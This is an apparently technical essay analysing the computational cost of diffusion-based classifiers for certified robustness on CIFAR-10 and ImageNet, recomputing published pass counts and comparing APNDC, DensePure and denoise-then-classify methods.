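Researchers usually measure a diffusion model's computation by the number of function evaluations (NFE), which counts forward passes of its network. A plain diffusion classifier runs the denoiser once for each of K classes at each of T' noise levels, so one prediction takes K × T' passes, compared with one for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, a prediction takes 1,000 passes with 100 noise levels and 10,000 passes with 1,000 noise levels.

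A certificate from randomized smoothing requires N votes, each a complete prediction on a new noised copy, so it takes N × K × T' passes. APNDC adds N passes because it also denoises each copy once without a label, and the Certify procedure uses another 100 or so votes to guess the winning class. Neither changes the total much when N is 10,000.

### Predicting with the smoothed classifier

A user who wants only the smoothed classifier's label needs far fewer votes than one who also wants a certified radius. Carlini and colleagues give ten noised copies as a typical number for predicting and 100,000 for certifying. Predicting only requires finding the leading class. The certified radius depends on a lower bound on that class's share of the votes, and more votes bring the bound closer to the true share, which increases the radius.

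The Predict procedure needs at least eleven copies to return a label with the same confidence as in the certificates. In a two-sided test at α = 0.001, ten unanimous votes give a p-value of 0.00195, which is above the threshold, and eleven give 0.00098. With 100 noise levels on CIFAR-10, APNDC therefore needs at least 11,000 passes for a prediction at this confidence, and about 100,000 if the vote is close enough to require 100 copies. A certificate from 10,000 votes needs ten million passes.

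### Seconds per prediction

In their work on robustness under attack, Chen and colleagues timed several classifiers on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. T is the total number of noise levels. RDC takes five extra passes because it adjusts the image before classifying it.

| Classifier | Passes per CIFAR-10 prediction | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure, lighter setting | 101 | 0.60 |
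| RDC with a multi-head network | T + 5 | 1.43 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | K × T | 9.76 |
| RDC with the original network | K × T + 5 | 9.86 |
| Score-based generative classifier (2021) | 30 × K × T | 15.78 |

The plain diffusion classifier is almost 1,000 times slower than an ordinary network. If T is 1,000, it completes each pass in about a millisecond, compared with six milliseconds for DiffPure. DiffPure must run its denoising steps in sequence, whereas a diffusion classifier can process many labels and noise levels in parallel. The 2021 classifier takes only 1.6 times as long as the plain diffusion classifier, although the table lists 30 times as many passes for it, so pass counts don't reliably predict running time when the methods differ greatly.

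At one millisecond per pass, an APNDC certificate on CIFAR-10 would take about 2.7 hours with 100 noise levels and 27 hours with 1,000. Certifying 512 images at three levels of smoothing noise would then take about 170 days on one card with 100 noise levels, or almost five years with 1,000. These estimates are based on the speed of the plain classifier, and a newer card or several cards would reduce the time.

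Denoise-then-classify is much faster because each vote needs only one pass of the denoiser and one of the classifier. Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noised CIFAR-10 images per second on an A100 data-centre card, so 100,000 votes take about two minutes. For full-size ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image. At that rate, the 10,000 votes they used for each certificate take about four hours.

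### The published counts for CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues state that an APNDC certificate on CIFAR-10 takes 10⁸ passes with 100 noise levels and 10⁹ with 1,000. Both figures are ten times too high for their settings, because 10,000 votes × 10 classes × 100 levels is 10⁷ passes, and 1,000 levels brings it to 10⁸.

Their figure for DensePure, 4 × 10⁸, also seems to be ten times too high. In their breakdown for ImageNet, each DensePure vote takes 40 random draws of ten denoising steps each. With the same settings and 100,000 votes, the total for CIFAR-10 is 4 × 10⁷ passes. The two errors cancel in the ratio, so APNDC with 100 noise levels does use a quarter as many passes as DensePure.

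But that advantage comes entirely from using fewer votes. An APNDC vote takes 1,001 passes, while a DensePure vote takes 400 denoising passes and 40 passes of an ordinary classifier. With the same number of votes, APNDC would need more than twice as many passes. The table gives the recomputed totals, along with totals for every method at 10,000 votes.

| Method on CIFAR-10 | Passes per vote | Votes used | Total passes | Total for 10,000 votes |
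|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained network | 1 | 100,000 | 1 × 10⁵ | 1 × 10⁴ |
| Denoise once, then classify | 2 | 100,000 | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 × 10⁴ |
| DensePure | 440 | 100,000 | 4.4 × 10⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁶ |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 1,001 | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁷ |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 10,001 | 10,000 | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ |

(A pass does not cost the same in every row, because the networks differ in size.)

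APNDC gets its best results with 1,000 noise levels. At that setting, its certificate takes more than twice as many passes as DensePure's, even with a tenth as many votes.

### The same noisy image for every class

At each noise level, the classifier draws one noisy image x_t and denoises it under every label, instead of drawing a new x_t for each label. This is the simplest way to save computation, and it has no downside.

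Only the differences between the labels' losses affect the prediction. If A and B are the estimated losses under two labels, the variance of their difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

The covariance is zero with separate noise draws but usually large and positive with a shared draw, because some noise patterns are harder to remove whatever the label. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels this shared difficulty.

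The earlier Gaussian example shows how much sharing noise can help. Suppose the number 0.4 is one of 3,072 pixel values, the two classes have the same distribution in all the others, and the image lies exactly at their common mean in those other pixels. At noise level 0.5, the wrong label's expected error exceeds the right label's by 0.40. An estimate of this difference from one pair of draws has a standard deviation of 6.9 with separate noise and 0.5 with shared noise. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.2, half the size of the difference, would take about 1,200 draws with separate noise and seven with shared noise.

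Sharing noise does not always help. If the image is the single number 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.40 with separate noise and 0.50 with shared noise. The same noise then moves the estimate towards one class mean and away from the other, which makes the covariance negative. Photographs are more like the example with 3,072 values, since most of the difficulty of removing noise is unrelated to the label.

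In their earlier experiments, Chen and colleagues found that sharing noise between classes improved neither accuracy nor robustness. Those experiments used every noise level, and averaging over so many draws already removes most of the randomness. Sharing helps when the classifier uses few levels. With shared noise, they found that the plain classifier could use as few as eight noise levels on CIFAR-10, or 80 passes per prediction, without losing accuracy on unattacked images.

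### Fewer noise levels

Accuracy on unattacked images alone does not justify such a large reduction in the number of levels. In the earlier experiments under attack, using fewer levels barely changed ordinary accuracy but greatly reduced robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that with few levels, the classifier's score no longer follows the log-likelihood closely. Results were similar whether they spaced the levels evenly or took only the lowest ones.

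Certificates are also more sensitive than ordinary accuracy, because a few extra wrong votes can prevent certification at a large radius. The table shows APNDC's certified accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 as the number of levels falls from 1,000 to 100.

| Radius | 1,000 levels | 100 levels | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.2 | 80.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 54.5 | 50.8 | 3.7 |
| 1.0 | 38.2 | 35.2 | 3.0 |

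Chen and colleagues describe the loss as about 3% at all radii, which fairly summarizes these figures. This contradicts the claim in their introduction that the tenfold saving on CIFAR-10 does not compromise certified robustness. The losses correspond to 8, 19 and 15 of the 512 test images.

They also say that APNDC with 100 levels is still the state of the art at radius 0.75, but its 50.8% is only two images ahead of DensePure's 50.4% and behind the 52.4% their own table gives for the ensemble of Horváth and colleagues.

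### Sift-and-refine

The number of classes is a greater obstacle on ImageNet. With 1,000 classes and 100 noise levels, a single vote takes 100,000 passes. The sift-and-refine algorithm reduces this by discarding unlikely classes early:

1. Start with all K classes as candidates.
2. At one noise level, compute the loss of every candidate.
3. Find the candidate with the smallest loss, and discard every class whose loss exceeds it by more than a fixed threshold.
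4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at a few more noise levels, each time with only the remaining candidates.
5. Reset the losses of the survivors to zero, add up their losses over a longer list of noise levels, and vote for the class with the smallest total.

The algorithm spends less time on easy images because most classes fall outside the threshold immediately. A blurred or ambiguous copy leaves more candidates for the slower final stage.

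The sifting must start again for every noised copy. Choosing one shortlist from the original image and using it for all the votes would be faster, but the smoothing certificate would no longer hold, because a change to the image could also change the shortlist.

The main risk is that the algorithm discards the right class based on a single noise level. A larger threshold makes this less likely but leaves more candidates. The best threshold may also depend on the noise level. In the one-dimensional example, the two labels' errors differ by 0.0024 at σ = 0.1 and by 1.02 at σ = 1, so a threshold of 0.1 on the unweighted error would discard the wrong class at σ = 1 but never at σ = 0.1.

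A safer rule would discard a class only once its partial loss exceeds another class's total loss. The loss is a sum of terms that are never negative, so that class could no longer win, and discarding it could not change the vote. But the totals for different classes are usually close, so most classes would remain until almost all the noise levels had been evaluated. The rule would therefore save little computation, and large savings require discarding classes that might still have won.

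### Times on ImageNet

Chen and colleagues give approximate times for certifying one ImageNet image at 64 by 64 pixels on an RTX 3090:

| Method | Votes | Seconds per certificate | Equivalent | Seconds per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC without sifting | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁶ | 35 days | 3,000 |
| APNDC with sift-and-refine | 1,000 | 1 × 10⁵ | 28 hours | 100 |
| DensePure | 10,000 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3.5 days | 30 |

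"Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier" concludes that APNDC is more efficient than DensePure. This is true of the certificates computed in the paper, but each DensePure vote takes less than a third as long as an APNDC vote. With 1,000 votes, DensePure would finish in about eight hours.

Sifting makes APNDC 30 times faster. The time without sifting is already based on 100 noise levels instead of 1,000, and counting that reduction as a further factor of ten gives a total speedup of 300. This is less than the 1,000-fold reduction in computation on ImageNet claimed for the time-saving techniques in the introduction.

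This algorithm cannot achieve a 1,000-fold speedup in practice. The first round of sifting must evaluate all 1,000 classes at at least one noise level, so each vote takes at least 1,000 passes. The speedup therefore cannot exceed 100 compared with evaluating every class at 100 levels. It could reach 1,000 compared with using 1,000 levels, but only if the classifier discarded every class but one after a single noise level. The measured speedup of 30 implies about 3,300 passes per vote, if every pass takes the same time. The algorithm would need that many if the first round left 23 classes and the final stage compared them at 100 levels.

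The effect of sifting on accuracy is unknown, because APNDC's only published ImageNet results use it. Running 512 images without sifting for a direct comparison would take about 49 years on one card. Even with sifting, certifying them at one level of smoothing noise takes about 590 days. A smaller test could compare votes with and without sifting on a few thousand noised copies, since a vote without sifting takes 50 minutes and the votes can run on many cards at once.

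### A network that scores all classes at once

Another approach removes the factor K. A normal conditional network predicts the noise for one label at a time. Chen and colleagues changed its last layer to give a separate prediction for each of the K labels in a single pass, a design they call multi-head diffusion. Classifying an input then takes T' passes instead of K × T'.

With the normal denoising objective, the network reached only 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although its pictures were about as good as the original design's (the two scored 3.14 and 3.13 on FID, a standard measure of image quality). All the heads shared the same internal features, and their predictions were almost identical. A network can therefore generate good pictures without separating the labels well enough to classify accurately. Exaggerating the difference between labelled and unlabelled predictions did not help,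 and training with a classification loss destroyed the network's robustness.

Distillation worked better. Starting from a diffusion model trained without labels, the researchers taught the multi-head network over 100 epochs to copy a pretrained conditional model's prediction for every label. In RDC, this cut the time per prediction from 9.86 seconds to 1.43, a factor of seven. Accuracy on unattacked images rose by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell by 4.4 points under the L∞ attack and 2.7 under the L2 attack. The researchers state that accuracy and robustness remain intact, which does not account for these losses under attack.

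A multi-head network could also be used in APNDC, where it would reduce the number of passes for a CIFAR-10 certificate with 100 levels from 10⁷ to about 10⁶. Chen and colleagues rejected it for their certificates because they wanted a single existing model without further training. Distillation would also be harder on ImageNet, because the original model must make 1,000 predictions for each noisy training image.

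### Savings that did not work

Before settling on sift-and-refine, Chen and colleagues tried discarding classes on a fixed schedule. In one version, the classifier scored all 1,000 ImageNet classes at two noise levels and kept the best 500. It scored those at three more levels and kept 80, then scored the 80 at ten more and kept 40. It compared the last 40 at another 35 levels. This takes 5,700 passes, while scoring every class at all 50 levels takes 50,000.

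That schedule was the most accurate of the 16 they tested, at 59.18%. (In the text, they name a slightly different schedule as the best, one that keeps 400 classes after the first round, but the results table does not include it with the same noise levels.) The worst schedule reached 54.10%. Extra computation did not reliably help, since the schedule that used the most, at 8,000 passes, reached only 56.05%. The percentages are consistent with a test on 512 images, which would give each one a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the ranking of the better schedules is uncertain. Without a result for the full classifier, it is also unclear how much the pruning reduced accuracy.

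Using the same noise at every noise level did not help either. Sharing noise between labels works because the classifier subtracts their losses. But the classifier adds up the label differences from all noise levels, and independent random errors partly cancel in that sum. In the one-dimensional example, a shared draw pushes the difference between the labels in the same direction at every level. With ten levels of equal variance, the variance of the sum would be ten times as large as with independent draws.

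More sophisticated numerical integration over noise levels, such as Gaussian quadrature, did not change ordinary or certified accuracy. This suggests that, with the number of levels used, their spacing was not a significant source of error.

Consistency models and similar networks are trained to generate a picture in one or a few steps. In an earlier paper, Chen and colleagues had hoped that such models would reduce the number of noise levels the classifier needs. They later found that these models determine a picture's class at high noise and only refine details at lower noise. At low noise, the predictions for different labels are therefore too similar to separate the classes, and at high noise too little of the input remains for an accurate decision. Even with a fast generator, the classifier still needs informative errors at intermediate noise levels.

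### Newer ways to make passes cheaper

Much recent work on accelerating diffusion models concerns image generation. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, divides the methods into those that reduce the number of passes and those that reduce the computation in each pass. Halving both makes generation four times faster. A diffusion classifier can't directly use a shorter sequence of generation steps, but it could benefit from less computation per pass.

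Pruning, which removes parts of a trained network, can make it faster. *OBS-Diff* (2025) reports that removing 30% of one block of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large made that block 1.31 times faster. If the whole ImageNet classifier sped up by the same factor, a certificate with sifting would take 21 hours instead of 28. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large itself could not replace the model in APNDC because, like DiT, it adds noise to compressed images.

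A pruned pixel-space model could serve as a base classifier, and the certificate would remain valid however pruning changed the model, but how accurate the classifier would be is an open question. Developers usually check that a pruned network still generates good pictures, but the multi-head experiments show that a model can keep its picture quality while losing the differences in loss between labels. The survey describes one method, Diff-Pruning, that estimates each parameter's importance from its effect on the diffusion loss across noise levels. This is closer to what a classifier needs, although preserving the loss under each label does not guarantee preserving the much smaller differences between labels.

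Two other approaches from 2025 would avoid the K × T' passes by changing the classifier. Yagoda and colleagues attach a small trained classifier to a frozen diffusion network, so each prediction takes only one pass. Diffusion networks already accept noisy images, so this method could serve as the base classifier in randomized smoothing if the small classifier were trained at the smoothing noise level. The autoregressive image classifier mentioned earlier needs no sum over noise levels, but it models clean images, so it would need a denoiser in front of it or retraining on noised images.

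### What the extra computation buys

Among the diffusion classifiers, APNDC's extra unlabelled pass gives the largest accuracy gain for the compute it adds. With 100 noise levels, it adds 0.1% to EPNDC's compute and raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.3 points at radius 0.25, 15.1 at 0.75 and 10.8 at 1.0.

The comparison with denoise-then-classify is much less favourable to APNDC. The next table shows its lead in certified accuracy, in percentage points, over the fine-tuned vision transformer of Carlini and colleagues.

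| APNDC setting | Passes relative to denoise-then-classify | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 noise levels | 50 times | +1.4 | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| 1,000 noise levels | 500 times | +2.9 | +5.8 | +2.7 |

The difference in time is similar or larger. Denoise-then-classify takes about two minutes on an A100, while APNDC takes an estimated 2.7 or 27 hours on an RTX 3090. The transformer used extra training data and fine-tuning, which APNDC does not need, but fine-tuning happens only once, whereas APNDC repeats its additional work for every certificate. For anyone who can train a classifier, denoise-then-classify gives most of the certified accuracy with a small fraction of the computation.

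The best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between votes and noise levels also depends on the radius. Increasing either one tenfold adds the same number of passes. At radius 0.25 with σ_τ = 0.25, going from 1,000 votes to 10,000 raises the permitted share of wrong votes only slightly, so it certifies few extra images. Someone who needs only this radius could use 1,000 votes and 100 noise levels, which takes 10⁶ passes, or about 16 minutes at one millisecond per pass. At radius 0.75, 1,000 votes cannot certify any image at this σ_τ, and going from 10,000 votes to 100,000 triples the permitted share of wrong votes. At this radius, more votes might help more than the additional noise levels used for APNDC's best results, but the published experiments do not test this.

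Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the computation limits real-world use and describe the benefits as primarily theoretical. Since they have evidence that eight noise levels are enough for ordinary accuracy, a useful experiment would be to measure certified accuracy with a multi-head network, eight levels and 10,000 votes. This would take about 90,000 passes, fewer than denoise-then-classify uses for 100,000 votes. The result would show how much of APNDC's lead depends on its large number of passes.
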